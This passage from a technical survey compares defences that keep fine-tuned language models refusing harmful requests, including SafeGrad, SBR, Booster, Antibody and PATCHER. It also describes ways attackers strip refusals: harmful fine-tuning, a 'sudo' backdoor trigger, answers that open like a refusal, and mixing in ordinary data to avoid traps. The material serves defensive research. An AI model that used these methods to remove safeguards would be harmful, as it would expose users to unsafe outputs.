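on customer data: minimise f_customer(w) + (ρ/2) ‖w − w_last‖²

Here w_last denotes the weights at the most recent switch, and ρ corresponds to λ. By default, the provider trains for 100 steps on refusals, then 900 on the customer's data, and repeats. Alternation alone lowered the harmful score only slightly for Llama2-7B fine-tuned on SST2. Averaged over harmful ratios from 0 to 0.3, the score was 48.3 with plain fine-tuning, 46.1 with alternation, and 39.6 with both alternation and the distance penalty.

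Using the distance penalty without any safety data gave an even lower score, 32.5, but accuracy fell from 94.8% to 87.0%. In that version, the penalty always pulls the weights towards the original aligned model. In the full method, w_last changes at every switch, so Lisa restricts how far the model moves in each period but not how far it moves in total. The team also proves that, if ρ is large enough, training converges to a stationary point of the two losses combined, which may or may not be a safe model.

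Lisa becomes less effective as the share of harmful data grows. Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SafeGrad*, found that the harmful score of Gemma-3-4B with Lisa rose from 13.1 at a harmful ratio of 0.05 to 44.5 at 0.25, not far below the undefended model's 53.8.

An experiment in *Safety Anchor* suggests that distance from the aligned weights is the wrong thing to limit. The researchers trained a model on 500 harmful examples with a penalty on this distance. Between steps 60 and 600, the harmful score rose from 8 to 73 while the distance barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.88. Ordinary training on film reviews moved the weights by more than 2, so the harmful weights were closer to the aligned model than the harmless ones. The experiment does not test the full Lisa method, which also trains on safety data.

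AsFT tries to take direction into account. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AsFT*, subtract the base model's weights from the aligned model's to get an alignment direction. They then split the customer's update ΔW into a part along that direction and a part perpendicular to it, and penalise the perpendicular part:

L = L_task + λ ‖ΔW_perpendicular‖²

AsFT needs no safety examples, but it needs the base model, which a provider that trained its own model would have. For cases where the base model is unavailable, the team describes a version that estimates a harmful direction from harmful data instead. This version lowered the average harmful score on AGNEWS from 14.8 to 9.0, while standard AsFT lowered it to 3.2.

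Yang and colleagues justify the penalty with measurements on Llama-2-7B. The cosine between the alignment direction and updates from harmful training was about 0.0006, compared with 0.0085 for random directions, which they take as evidence that harmful updates are especially close to perpendicular. But in a space with millions of dimensions, nearly every update is almost perpendicular to any given direction. The squared cosine is the share of an update's squared length that lies along the alignment direction, and even for a random update this share is less than 0.01%. If the alignment direction is one long vector, AsFT penalises nearly the whole of every update, harmful or not, and is almost the same as a penalty on total distance.

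The paper's projection formula can also be applied to each weight matrix separately. But if the weight difference is a square matrix of full rank, the formula then treats every update as aligned and penalises nothing, so the code presumably uses some approximation.

Yang and colleagues also found that the models stayed safe over much larger movements along the alignment direction than along a harmful one. This does not make perpendicular movement dangerous in general, since they cite earlier work in which models stayed safe under moderate random changes, which are also nearly perpendicular. In another experiment, penalising only the part of the movement along the alignment direction gave no protection, but that would be expected if this part is tiny. A plain distance penalty of the same strength would be a more useful control.

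AsFT worked well in its developers' own tests. With a harmful ratio of 0.1, it lowered the harmful score of Llama-2-7B-Chat on AGNEWS from 17.6 to 4.0 without reducing accuracy. Its results were erratic in Wang and colleagues' GSM8K tests, where attack success on HarmBench was 7.0% for a one-billion-parameter Llama model but 95.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, which was higher than with no defence.

SafeGrad changes the update itself. At each step, the provider computes one gradient from the customer's batch, g_user, and another from safety examples, g_safe. If their dot product is negative, the customer's step would make the model less safe, so SafeGrad removes the conflicting part:

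g′ = g_user − [(g_user · g_safe) / ‖g_safe‖²] g_safe

It then adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ, and takes a step against the total.

Suppose a model has two weights, with g_user = (4, −5) and g_safe = (1, 2). The dot product is 4 − 10 = −6, and the squared length of g_safe is 5. SafeGrad therefore adds 1.2 times g_safe to the customer's gradient:

g′ = (4, −5) + 1.2 × (1, 2) = (5.2, −2.6)

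The dot product of g′ and g_safe is 5.2 − 5.2 = 0, so a small step against g′ leaves the safety loss unchanged. With ρ = 1, the total is (6.2, −0.6). The table shows the approximate effect of one step at a learning rate of 0.01:

| Gradient used | Value | Change in customer's loss | Change in safety loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer's only | (4, −5) | −0.41 | +0.06 |
| Simple sum of the two | (5, −3) | −0.35 | +0.01 |
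| SafeGrad | (6.2, −0.6) | −0.28 | −0.05 |

In this example, SafeGrad makes about a third less progress on the customer's task but reaches a lower safety loss. The customer's gradient and the safety gradient conflict much less in practice. Their cosine is −0.42 here, but Yi and colleagues measured 0.02 with no harmful data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, the projection removes a component only 5% as long as the customer's gradient, although small changes can add up over many steps.

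SafeGrad's safety loss may matter as much as its projection. By default, SafeGrad minimises the KL divergence between the tuned and aligned models on harmful prompts, rather than training on refusals directly. With ten safety examples, this gave a harmful score of 4.6, compared with 31.5 for ordinary training on refusals. The paper's ablations do not include the KL loss without the projection, so they do not show how much each contributes.

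On Gemma-3-4B, SafeGrad kept the harmful score between 3.3 and 4.4 as the harmful ratio rose from 0.05 to 0.25, and its average accuracy was only 0.6 points below that of plain fine-tuning. The main drawback was that it used 3.8 times as much computation as plain fine-tuning, measured as GPU memory multiplied by time.

The optimiser could also weaken SafeGrad's protection. The projection guarantees that g′ does not conflict with the safety gradient, but Yi and colleagues use AdamW, which then rescales each weight's gradient separately. If AdamW shrank the first component of g′ to a tenth of its size, the result would be (0.52, −2.6), which conflicts with the safety gradient again because its dot product with g_safe is −4.68. Applying the projection after the rescaling would avoid this.

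### Hidden states

Asif and Amiri (2026), in *RefusalGuard*, penalise changes to the part of the hidden state that they associate with refusal. They leave the model's weights frozen and instead train small modules that edit the hidden states at selected layers. Before training, they extract several refusal directions per layer from the aligned model. If P is the projection onto the space that these directions span, and δ is an edit, the objective is

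L = L_task + λ · average of ‖Pδ‖²

With a single refusal direction r̂ = (0.6, 0.8), an edit of (1, −2) has a component of 0.6 − 1.6 = −1 along r̂, so the penalty is 1. The rest of the edit, (1.6, −1.2), is perpendicular to r̂ and adds nothing to the penalty. The method needs examples to find the refusal directions, but during training it computes the penalty only on the customer's data.

In the main test, Asif and Amiri fine-tuned each model on only ten harmful examples. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, attack success on AdvBench was 70.5% with LoRA and 0.9% with RefusalGuard. With RefusalGuard, it stayed at or below 2% on two other benchmarks. Edits without the penalty also damaged the refusal directions, so freezing the weights alone does not explain the protection.

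RefusalGuard's models did worse than the LoRA models on ordinary tasks, with GSM8K accuracy falling from 76.0% to 67.0% for Llama and from 70.5% to 60.4% for Gemma-2-9B. Asif and Amiri attribute this to the restriction on learning. But the ten training examples contained no mathematics, so the restriction had no useful learning to block. The edits more likely damaged the models' existing abilities.

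RefusalGuard's penalty also misses indirect effects, because it covers only what the edits themselves change along the refusal directions and not how they alter the output of later layers. In the made-up model from the section on safety heads, head A detected a harmful request and wrote a signal perpendicular to r̂, which later heads converted into a refusal. An edit that erased A's signal would have no component along r̂, so it would incur no penalty even though it would prevent the refusal.

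*Safety Anchor*, which like Surgery appeared at ICML 2026, argues that any constraint inside the network can be bypassed in a similar way. Many different weight settings give a large model the same behaviour, so an optimiser that cannot reach one will find another. To show this, the researchers restricted harmful fine-tuning to very small random subspaces. For each weight matrix they used a rank-1 adapter, fixed one of its two vectors at random and trained only the other. All eight attempts gave harmful scores above 65, and the resulting updates were almost perpendicular to one another, so a defence that blocks a few harmful directions leaves many others open.

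Their alternative, Safety Bottleneck Regularization (SBR), constrains the last hidden state before the model chooses a token. For each harmful prompt x in a small set of anchors, the provider stores the aligned model's final-layer state at the last token, h_ref(x). Training then minimises

L_task + λ · average of ‖h(x) − h_ref(x)‖²

The anchor prompts need no answers, and SBR uses eight of them by default, with λ = 50. On Llama-3.1-8B, SBR lowered the average harmful score over four customer tasks from 70.7 to 5.7, with almost no change in accuracy and about 7% training overhead. A single anchor prompt was enough to lower the harmful score on SST2 to about 6.

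The harmful score depended heavily on which layer was penalised. The same kind of penalty gave a score of 76.8 at layer 2, 55.9 at layer 30, and 5.8 at the final layer, 32. With the penalty at layer 30, the two unconstrained layers after it were enough for the model to become harmful again.

SBR constrains only the final-layer state at the end of the prompt, which determines the probabilities for the first token of the answer and nothing else. When the model writes later tokens, its attention heads read the prompt's states from earlier layers, which SBR does not constrain. SBR must therefore protect the rest of the answer indirectly, either because opening with a refusal leads the model to continue refusing or because keeping the final state fixed also discourages changes in earlier layers.

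An attacker could exploit this by uploading harmful answers that begin with the same token as a refusal, as in the *GradShield* experiment. With SBR, a model could keep the aligned probability of "I" on every anchor and still learn to continue with "can help" instead of "cannot". *Safety Anchor* reports no test of this attack, but it does test a backdoor attack in which the word "sudo" at the end of a prompt triggered harmful answers. SBR lowered the harmful score on triggered prompts from 65.7 to 4.7, although none of its anchors contained the trigger.

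### Choosing λ

All these penalties balance the pull of the customer's data against the pull of the aligned model. A simple case shows when this can work. Suppose a weight starts at 0, the data's loss is (a/2)(w − 1)², and the penalty is (λ/2)w². The total is lowest at

w = a / (a + λ)

where a measures how strongly the data pulls the weight towards 1. Let a be 10 for a weight that the customer's task needs and 1 for a weight that the harmful examples push. At λ = 3, the first weight moves 77% of the way and the second 25%. At λ = 30, they move 25% and 3%, so the model is safer but learns much less of the task. If the customer uploads twice as many harmful examples and a rises from 1 to 2, the harmful weight moves 40% of the way at λ = 3.

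A uniform penalty therefore works only if the training signal from the task is stronger than the signal from the harmful data. The provider does not know how much harmful data a customer has uploaded, so it must choose λ for a bad case, which lowers accuracy for customers with clean data. The trade-off is easier if the penalty mostly affects things the task does not need to change, which is the main reason to measure it on harmful prompts.

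The published results show a fairly mild trade-off. On SST2, raising SBR's λ from 50 to 200 lowered the harmful score from 5.8 to 4.1 and accuracy from 94.2% to 92.9%. Raising SafeGrad's ρ from 0.5 to 100 improved the harmful score by about one point and cost about one point of accuracy. For Lisa, raising ρ from 0 to 10 lowered the harmful score from 49.0 to 36.3, again for about one point of accuracy. Yang and colleagues found that AsFT worked for any λ between 0.1 and 10. (The values cannot be compared between methods, because the penalties are in different units.)

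SBR, SafeGrad and Lisa were all tested on film reviews, which aligned models can already classify well. Qwen2.5-7B scored 87.2% on SST2 before any fine-tuning, so even a regulariser that prevented almost all learning would have reduced its final accuracy only slightly. On GSM8K, where the model had much more to learn, Constrained SFT prevented almost all the improvement. A provider should therefore choose λ by testing on a task that the model cannot yet do.

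The length of training also matters. The formula for w gives the value that training eventually converges to, but a short run may stop long before reaching it. In *Safety Anchor*, several defences that looked effective at first had harmful scores above 30 within ten epochs. A value of λ that is safe for three epochs may be too low for a customer who trains for twenty.

### What each method assumes about the cause

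The methods imply different accounts of how fine-tuning weakens refusal. Lisa treats the problem as forgetting that gets worse as the weights drift. The stress test in *Safety Anchor* is evidence against using the distance the weights have drifted to measure this forgetting.

SafeGrad attributes the damage to conflict between the customer's gradient and the safety gradient. This explanation fits harmful data better than benign data. Yi and colleagues found almost no conflict on a clean dataset, but fine-tuning on benign data can still remove refusals. It did so in Guo's experiments even with examples chosen for their low conflict. When conflict is this low, the projection would rarely activate, and any protection would have to come from the added safety gradient.

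RefusalGuard is based on the idea that fine-tuning displaces the hidden-state directions that produce refusal. Asif and Amiri show that these directions shift as attack success rises, which agrees with the drift Du's team measured. As with that earlier work, the shift and the rise in attack success could happen together without one causing the other.

Constrained SFT, PACT and SBR rely on fewer assumptions about what happens inside the model. They require only that a refusal depends on a few output tokens, mostly early ones, which Qi's experiments support fairly well. This assumption is also compatible with the evidence that a fine-tuned model can still recognise harmful requests. However, a penalty on a few tokens may leave the rest of the answer unprotected.

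The benchmark results do not show which account is right, partly because they change so much from one paper to another. The table compares each method's results in its designers' own tests with those from another team. Each cell gives the harmful score or attack success rate without and with the defence:

| Method | Designers' test | Another team's test |
|---|---|---|
| Constrained SFT | about 88 → 4.6 | 67.8 → 25.9 (*Safety Anchor*) |
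| SafeGrad | 51.0 → 3.9 | 27.6 → 18.5 (Liu and colleagues) |
| AsFT | 17.6 → 4.0 | 95.0 → 70.5 (Wang and colleagues) |
| Lisa | 51.6 → 40.2 | 67.8 → 52.5 (*Safety Anchor*) |

Three of the four methods did much better in their designers' tests than in another team's. The exception is Lisa, with a reduction of just over a fifth in both. The tests used different models, datasets and judges, and Liu's undefended model already scored about 15 without harmful data, which left SafeGrad less to remove. The table omits PACT, RefusalGuard and SBR because none of these papers includes an independent test of them.

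A penalty on attention patterns, such as Surgery's, acts inside the network. Unlike the other methods, Surgery is not designed to keep any quantity at its value in the aligned model, so it can change that model's behaviour as well as preserve it.

If the redundancy argument is right, a long enough attack should be able to get around Surgery. A model could satisfy the penalty on every head and still learn harmful answers through its value, output and MLP weights. The closest evidence is the layer experiment in *Safety Anchor*, where penalties at intermediate layers failed. But that experiment constrained one layer at a time, and Surgery may be harder to bypass because it constrains attention in every layer.

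Liu and colleagues used a milder attack, training for five epochs compared with 20 in *Safety Anchor*. Running Surgery in the harder setting and recording both the penalty and the harmful score would test the prediction directly. If the harmful score rose while the penalty stayed near zero, the fine-tuning would have bypassed the constraint.

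## Regularisers applied before the customer's fine-tuning

A provider can also add a regulariser during safety training, before any customer data arrives. This aims to make the model harder to turn harmful, whoever trains it later, which matters most for models with open weights. An attacker with enough data and training steps can probably make any model harmful, so the useful measure of a defence is how strong an attack it withstands.

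*Booster* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) compares its method with two earlier ones. Vaccine, from the same team, trains only on refusals. At each step it finds the small change to the model's internal embeddings that would most increase the loss on refusals, then trains the model to refuse despite that change. The hope is that later harmful training will shift the embeddings similarly. Representation Noising trains on harmful answers as well as refusals. It pushes the model's hidden states for the harmful answers towards random noise, so that an attacker has less harmful information to recover.

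Representation Noising and Vaccine lowered the harmful score only slightly in the default test, which fine-tuned Llama2-7B on 1,000 film-review examples with a harmful ratio of 0.1. The score was 33.7 after ordinary safety training, 32.1 with Representation Noising, 28.3 with Vaccine and 8.3 with Booster.

### Simulating one harmful step

Booster tries to make the model learn slowly from harmful data. During safety training, it simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and penalises the amount by which that step lowers the loss on harmful answers:

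minimise f(w) + λ [h(w) − h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

Here f is the loss on refusals, h is the loss on harmful answers, and α is the length of the simulated step. For small α, the bracket is roughly α‖∇h(w)‖, so the penalty measures how steep h is at w.

Suppose a model has a single weight w and harmful loss h(w) = 4 / (1 + e^(−w)). This curve is flat at both ends and steep in the middle. The table below compares two possible models with α = 0.5 and λ = 5. The last column assumes an attacker who moves w by half the slope at each step.

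| w | h before the step | h after the step | Penalty | Attack steps until h is below 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.92 | 2.49 | 2.17 | 3 |
| 3 | 3.81 | 3.70 | 0.57 | 14 |

The penalty is lower for the second model, which takes nearly five times as many steps to attack. But the attack still succeeds, and it speeds up as w moves off the flat part of the curve.

The exact gradient of the penalty requires second derivatives, which are expensive in a large model. Huang and colleagues ignore them and use

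∇f(w) + λ [∇h(w) − ∇h(w − α ∇h(w) / ‖∇h(w)‖)]

Each training step therefore needs three gradients: one on refusals, one on harmful answers, and one on the same harmful answers after the simulated step. Safety training took 1.86 hours instead of 0.54, but fine-tuning for each customer needed no extra computation.

The curve in the example is also flat at the bottom. At w = −3, the simulated step lowers h by only 0.07, because the model already gives harmful answers and has little left to learn. Only the refusal loss f keeps the model out of this flat region.

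Ordinary safety training raised the average loss on harmful answers from 1.58 to 3.92, but Booster raised it only to 1.74. These final losses correspond to typical token probabilities of 0.02 for ordinary training and 0.18 for Booster, so the Booster model assigns the text of harmful answers almost as high a probability as it did before safety training. It still refuses, probably because refusal depends mostly on the first few tokens. This could leave the model more exposed to prefilled answers, which the experiments do not cover.

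### How much attack Booster withstands

Booster's protection weakened steadily as the customer's dataset grew. The table shows harmful scores on the film-review task, always with a tenth of the data harmful:

| Customer examples | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 | 2,500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 13.6 | 33.7 | 63.9 | 74.0 | 75.3 |
| Vaccine | 4.5 | 28.3 | 53.6 | 66.7 | 73.8 |
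| Booster | 3.8 | 8.3 | 20.1 | 33.6 | 50.9 |

Every run lasted 20 epochs, so more examples also meant more training steps. Booster scored the same at 2,000 examples as ordinary safety training did at 1,000. By this measure, Booster roughly doubles the size of the attack needed, which is a small obstacle for someone who has downloaded the weights. With 250 harmful examples, about half the model's answers to harmful prompts were unsafe.

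A service can reduce harmful outputs further by combining Booster, which is applied before the customer's fine-tuning, with a defence that acts during it, such as Lisa. On GSM8K with 2,000 examples, the harmful score was 38.5 with Booster alone, 9.8 with Lisa alone and 2.0 with both.

Booster is also sensitive to its settings. The harmful score was 5.2 at λ = 20, 23.4 at λ = 50 and 77.2 at λ = 100, and step sizes well above the default raised it above 70. Booster worked about as well with 50 harmful examples for the simulated attack as with 5,000, but with 20 or fewer the score was above 50, worse than without the defence. The best settings vary by task, and the provider has to choose them before knowing what customers will upload.

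In *Antibody*, Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2026) tested Booster independently. They built separate datasets for safety training, attack and evaluation because those used in earlier work overlapped. Booster held up fairly well, lowering Llama-2-7B's harmful score from 23.9 to 9.1 on GSM8K with a harmful ratio of 0.2. Vaccine had almost no effect in the same test (23.6), and on film reviews it made the model more harmful.

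Both teams found that Booster barely helped when the customer's task was AlpacaEval, a set of general instructions. The harmful score fell from 40.7 to 36.7 in the original tests and from 39.5 to 36.9 in the new ones. The AlpacaEval runs lasted 100 epochs instead of 20, so either the longer training or the broader data could explain the small effect.

### Flattening and reweighting

Antibody adds two things to Booster's idea and changes how λ is set. Nguyen and colleagues start from the sharpness of the harmful loss, which is how far it could fall within a small distance of the current weights. Because they estimate this with one simulated step, the penalty is the same as Booster's. They then choose λ afresh at each training step:

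λ = max(0, ξ − (g_sharp · g_align) / ‖g_sharp‖²)

where g_sharp is the gradient of the sharpness, g_align is the gradient of the refusal loss, and ξ is a constant, set to 5. If g_sharp = (1, 0) and g_align = (2, 1), the refusal step already reduces sharpness and λ is 3. If g_align is (−2, 1), the refusal step increases sharpness and λ rises to 7. The combined gradient is (5, 1) in both cases, so the model flattens at the same rate.

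The first addition trains the model to refuse even after the simulated harmful step. The second applies during the customer's fine-tuning, so only a provider that runs this training can use it. For each example, it compares the probability of the customer's answer with that of a standard refusal:

r = log [p(answer | prompt) / p(refusal | prompt)]

A softmax over the batch turns these scores into weights. In a batch of two, a mathematics problem with r = 2 and a harmful example with r = −3 would get weights of 0.993 and 0.007, so the model would learn almost nothing from the harmful one.

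Adding the parts one at a time gave these results on GSM8K, again with a harmful ratio of 0.2:

| Defence | Harmful score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 23.9 | 10.9% |
| With flattening | 13.0 | 16.0% |
| With reweighting as well | 4.4 | 13.8% |
| With refusal after the simulated step (full Antibody) | 1.2 | 15.1% |

Much of the protection comes from reweighting, which anyone fine-tuning a downloaded model can leave out. Flattening alone gave a worse harmful score than Booster's 9.1. The closest test of how much protection would remain for open weights added the extra refusal term to Booster. With 1,000 customer examples, the term lowered the harmful score from 9.1 to 5.3, but with 2,500 it raised the score from 44.5 to 48.5.

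Antibody is a much stronger defence for a hosted service. Its harmful score stayed below 10 even after 100 epochs on GSM8K. The score began to rise sharply at a learning rate of 1e-4, ten times the default. AlpacaEval was again the hardest task, with a harmful score of 24.2. Safety training took nearly six times as long as usual, and each customer's fine-tuning took 0.46 hours instead of 0.26.

### Making harmful training damage the model

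SEAM, which appeared at ICLR 2026, is designed to make a model useless if an attacker succeeds in training it on harmful data. According to Nguyen and colleagues, SEAM and a similar method, CTRAP, cause optimisation for harmful answers to also degrade the model's general performance. CTRAP does this by simulating a step of harmful training and training the resulting model to answer ordinary prompts with a fixed string such as "error error". A real attack should then push the model towards the same collapse.

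To a first approximation, such a trap needs the gradients on harmful and ordinary data to point in opposing directions. Suppose the gradient is (3, 1) on harmful data and (−2, 1) on ordinary data, which gives a dot product of −5. At a learning rate of 0.01, a step on harmful data lowers the harmful loss by 0.10 and raises the ordinary loss by 0.05. If the attacker adds ordinary examples, the combined gradient is (1, 2), and each step lowers the harmful loss by 0.05 without changing the ordinary loss. In this example, the attacker avoids the trap by mixing in ordinary data and training for twice as long. A real trap may be harder to escape because the two gradients change as the model's weights change, but an evaluation should include attacks that mix in broad ordinary data.

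The idea suits open weights better than a hosted service, where a customer who accidentally uploaded a few harmful examples would get back a damaged model.

### Simulating a longer attack

Booster simulates only one attack step. In the one-weight example, that step lowered the harmful loss by just 0.11 at w = 3, even though 14 steps were enough to break the model. TAR, a defence from 2024, simulates many steps, but it computes a new attack for each round of defence, which takes a lot of compute.

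*Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-Time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) introduces a cheaper method called PATCHER. It fine-tunes a copy of the model on harmful data for 300 steps and records the total change in the weights, δ. It then trains the original model for 1,000 steps to refuse both with and without that change:

minimise α f(w + δ) + (1 − α) f(w)

with α = 0.5. After that it computes a new δ, and it repeats the cycle 15 times. In total this takes 4,500 attack steps, whereas a fresh attack for each of the 15,000 defence steps would take 4.5 million.

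The team supports longer simulated attacks with a bound on how far the gradient PATCHER uses can be from the one it would need. Relative to the size of the correct gradient, the error is at most about

η [M₋ T_test + M₊ G (T_test − T_train)]

where η is the learning rate, T_test and T_train are the lengths of the real and simulated attacks, and the other symbols are constants that describe the two loss functions. A longer simulated attack shrinks only the second term. Against a real attack of 2,000 steps, going from 50 to 300 simulated steps lowers the bound by at most 13%, whatever the constants are. In the experiments, 50 steps gave no robust protection and 300 gave much more, so the bound explains little of the improvement.

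Most of these experiments used full fine-tuning, which is the more relevant test for open weights. The default attack trained Qwen2.5-1.5B for 2,000 steps on 200 harmful examples and 800 mathematics problems. Attack success on three sets of harmful prompts was:

| Defence | AdvBench | BeaverTails | HEx-PHI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 56.0% | 38.8% | 58.6% |
| Vaccine | 72.6% | 48.5% | 71.7% |
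| Booster | 57.4% | 43.4% | 63.9% |
| TAR | 91.2% | 79.6% | 93.5% |
| PATCHER | 18.2% | 18.1% | 26.5% |

Booster gave no protection at all. TAR's result may be unfair to it, because the team shortened its training to match the other methods.

The size of PATCHER's advantage depends heavily on the judge. With Qwen3-Max, the judge behind these figures, PATCHER lowered average attack success by 59% relative to ordinary safety training. Rescoring with four other judges gave a reduction of only 22% to 27%. Most of the difference comes from the model with ordinary safety training, whose average attack success was 51% with Qwen3-Max but 14% to 22% with the other judges. PATCHER still had the lowest average with every judge.

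Changes to the attack also weakened PATCHER. When the harmful examples came from Toxic-DPO, a dataset PATCHER had not trained on, attack success on AdvBench was 71.4%, close to the 76.1% after ordinary safety training. Overall attack success was 44.9% with the RMSProp optimiser and above 40% with preference training that rewarded harmful answers over refusals. On the larger Llama3-8B, the default attack succeeded on 56.4% of AdvBench prompts with PATCHER, compared with 90.7% after ordinary safety training. Someone who has downloaded the weights can try different datasets, optimisers and training methods and keep whichever works best.

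PATCHER also works poorly for services that fine-tune with adapters. With LoRA at the default learning rate, attacks succeeded about as often against PATCHER as against ordinary safety training. Accuracy on the mathematics task was only 16.6% at rank 32, compared with 29.6% under full fine-tuning. At five times the default learning rate, attack success with LoRA rose above 60%. Training a model to resist changes to its weights seems to make it resist useful changes as well, at least when those changes are small.

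### Spreading refusal over more heads

Attention-head dropout is the closest counterpart to these methods at the level of individual heads. Huang and colleagues, who also developed the ablation method RDSHA, wanted refusal to depend on many heads so that an attacker could not defeat it by bypassing a few. During safety training, they set each head's output to zero with probability 0.5 and doubled it otherwise, which kept its average size unchanged. They applied dropout in every layer and turned it off after training.

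The earlier example, in which ten heads each add 0.5 to the log-odds of refusing, shows why dropout should spread refusal across heads. Without dropout, one head that adds 5 does just as well, and the loss on a refusal is 0.007 in both cases. With dropout, the single head is missing half the time, which raises the average loss to 0.35. When there are ten heads, some nearly always remain, so the average loss is only 0.02 and gradient descent favours this arrangement.

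The researchers fine-tuned four safety-trained chat models on their own responses to 256 harmful instructions. They also trained the models on their own responses to ordinary instructions, without dropout, to preserve general ability. After this training, harmful answers increased much more gradually as the researchers removed the top-ranked heads.

The models also resisted prompt attacks far better. The success rate of one adaptive attack fell from 100% to between 0% and 4%. The weakest result was for Qwen2-7B against AutoDAN-HGA, which evolves attack prompts with a genetic algorithm. That attack's success rate fell from 100% to 21%. The models refused harmless but suspicious-sounding questions about as often as before, and most benchmark scores fell by about a point or less.

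However, the team compared these models only with the originals, not with models that had the same extra training without dropout. Some of the improvement could therefore come from the extra training on refusals rather than the dropout.

The paper does not test the model against harmful fine-tuning, and there are reasons to doubt that the protection would carry over. Dropout prepares the model to lose some of its heads, whereas fine-tuning can change every head at once, as well as the MLP layers. Fine-tuning can also train a new component to push against refusal, like head E in the earlier made-up model, and that would work as well against ten heads as against one. However, PATCHER's training against weight changes also made its model more resistant to prompt attacks, so the two kinds of robustness may be related. A researcher could test whether dropout protects against harmful fine-tuning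 by running the same fine-tuning on two models, one trained with dropout and one trained on the same refusals without it.

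## Whether locating a behaviour shows where to defend it

Several of these defences start from a finding about which part of the model produces refusal or harmful behaviour, and then protect that part. The reasoning is that if refusal depends on that part, keeping it intact during the customer's training should preserve refusal. The part might be a set of layers, heads, neurons or directions, and the provider might freeze it or penalise changes to it.

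This argument is missing the premise that training cannot stop refusal while X stays intact. A defence that protects X needs this premise to be true. Ablation and patching can show that damage to X stops refusal, but they do not establish that training has no other way to stop it.

Suppose a made-up model refuses whenever a + b is above 1, where a comes from its lower layers and b from its upper layers. Harmful fine-tuning lowers the sum to 0.7:

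| Model | a | b | a + b | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aligned | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuned | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.7 | Complies |
| Fine-tuned, then a restored | 1.5 | −0.4 | 1.1 | Refuses |
| Fine-tuned with a frozen | 1.5 | −0.8 | 0.7 | Complies |

Restoring *a* brings refusal back, so refusal does depend on *a*. But freezing *a* doesn't protect refusal, because the optimiser lowers *b* further.

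### A precedent in knowledge editing

A similar problem arose in research on editing facts in language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) studied 652 facts in GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model. To locate each fact, they used causal tracing, a form of activation patching. They added noise to the words for the fact's subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then copied in MLP activations from a run without noise and measured how much of the answer's original probability returned.

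They then used ROME, a method that changes one MLP weight matrix, to overwrite each fact with a false one, and repeated this at different layers. If tracing shows where to edit, edits should work best at the layers where it finds the fact. But the tracing results explained only 1.6% of the variance in edit success, while the choice of layer explained 94.7% and the two together explained 94.8%.

These percentages slightly overstate the contrast. The edits scored above 96% on average at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from the last layer, leaving little for tracing to explain. The high scores matter more to a defender than the weak correlation, because an edit could replace a fact at almost any layer, regardless of where tracing had located it.

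Hase and colleagues also point out that researchers often confirm a location by editing it and checking that the behaviour changes. This test does not show whether editing somewhere else would have worked as well.

### Restoring refusal by patching

Lee and colleagues tested the same inference for refusal, using the six models from their probe experiments. They attacked these models with LoRA on the attention matrices and looked for the depth at which they could undo the damage. They ran the aligned and attacked models side by side on the same text. At one layer, they replaced the attacked model's hidden states with the aligned model's for every prompt token and each new answer token.

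The attacked model's layers below the patch then have no effect on the output, so the patched model works like a hybrid of the aligned model's lower layers and the attacked model's upper layers.

Refusal returned abruptly as the patch moved to later layers. In Llama-3.1-8B, after an attack with 100 harmful examples, patching layer 12 restored refusal on at most 5% of harmful prompts. Patching layer 15 restored it on 77% to 91%, depending on the training run. The team defines the transition depth as the first layer tested at which refusal reaches half its maximum. This was layer 15 in all three Llama runs and varied little between runs on the other models.

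The team also patched in hidden states from harmless prompts to check whether any large intervention would make the model refuse. These states restored refusal on at most 10% of prompts. States from a different harmful prompt restored it about half the time in the middle layers, so the recovery depended on what the aligned model had computed about the request.

These results seem to show where to defend the model. The attack had also changed the upper layers, but they still produced refusals when they received the right input from the lower layers. A provider might reasonably expect freezing all layers up to the transition depth to preserve refusal.

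### Freezing the same layers

The team repeated the attack with those layers frozen. The table shows results after fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples, with ranges over three runs. An answer counts as a refusal if it is fluent and contains a standard refusal phrase. A separate classifier, Llama Guard, judged which answers were unsafe.

| Model | Layers frozen | Refusals before attack | Refusals after attack, with freezing | Unsafe, no freezing | Unsafe, with freezing |
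|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18 of 32 | 92–96% | 0–1% | 94–98% | 89–92% |
| Tulu-3-8B | 16 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–3% | 89–94% | 53–74% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 17 of 32 | 99–100% | 0–2% | 84–94% | 49–72% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 21 of 40 | 99–100% | 0–1% | 89–95% | 23–63% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 32 of 48 | 97–99% | 0% | 92–98% | 65–84% |
| Yi-1.5-9B | 40 of 48 | 91–93% | 0–1% | 87–96% | 70–86% |

Freezing the lower layers did not preserve refusal in any of the six models, even though the frozen model has the same structure as the patched hybrid, with aligned lower layers and attacked upper layers. The hybrid's upper layers came from the original attack, where they changed together with the lower layers, and their changes alone were not enough to stop refusal. With the lower layers frozen, the optimiser had to lower the loss by changing the upper layers alone, and it did. As Lee and colleagues froze more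 of Llama, the total size of the weight update fell to 55% of its original value, but the average change to each trainable matrix rose to 157%.

Patching the newly attacked Llama model showed that the damage had moved, with the transition depth now at layer 27 or 28 instead of 15. Some upward shift was inevitable, because patching a frozen layer changes nothing. But layers 18 to 24 were free to change, and patching those did not restore refusal either, because the last few layers were enough to suppress it. In the other five models, the new transition was two to nine layers above the frozen part.

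The team also ran the test in reverse, copying hidden states from the attacked Llama model into the aligned one. Copying them at layers 28 and above eliminated refusal, while copying states from a model fine-tuned on harmless data left the refusal rate at 70% to 85%. This is good evidence that the late layers carried the effect of the attack.

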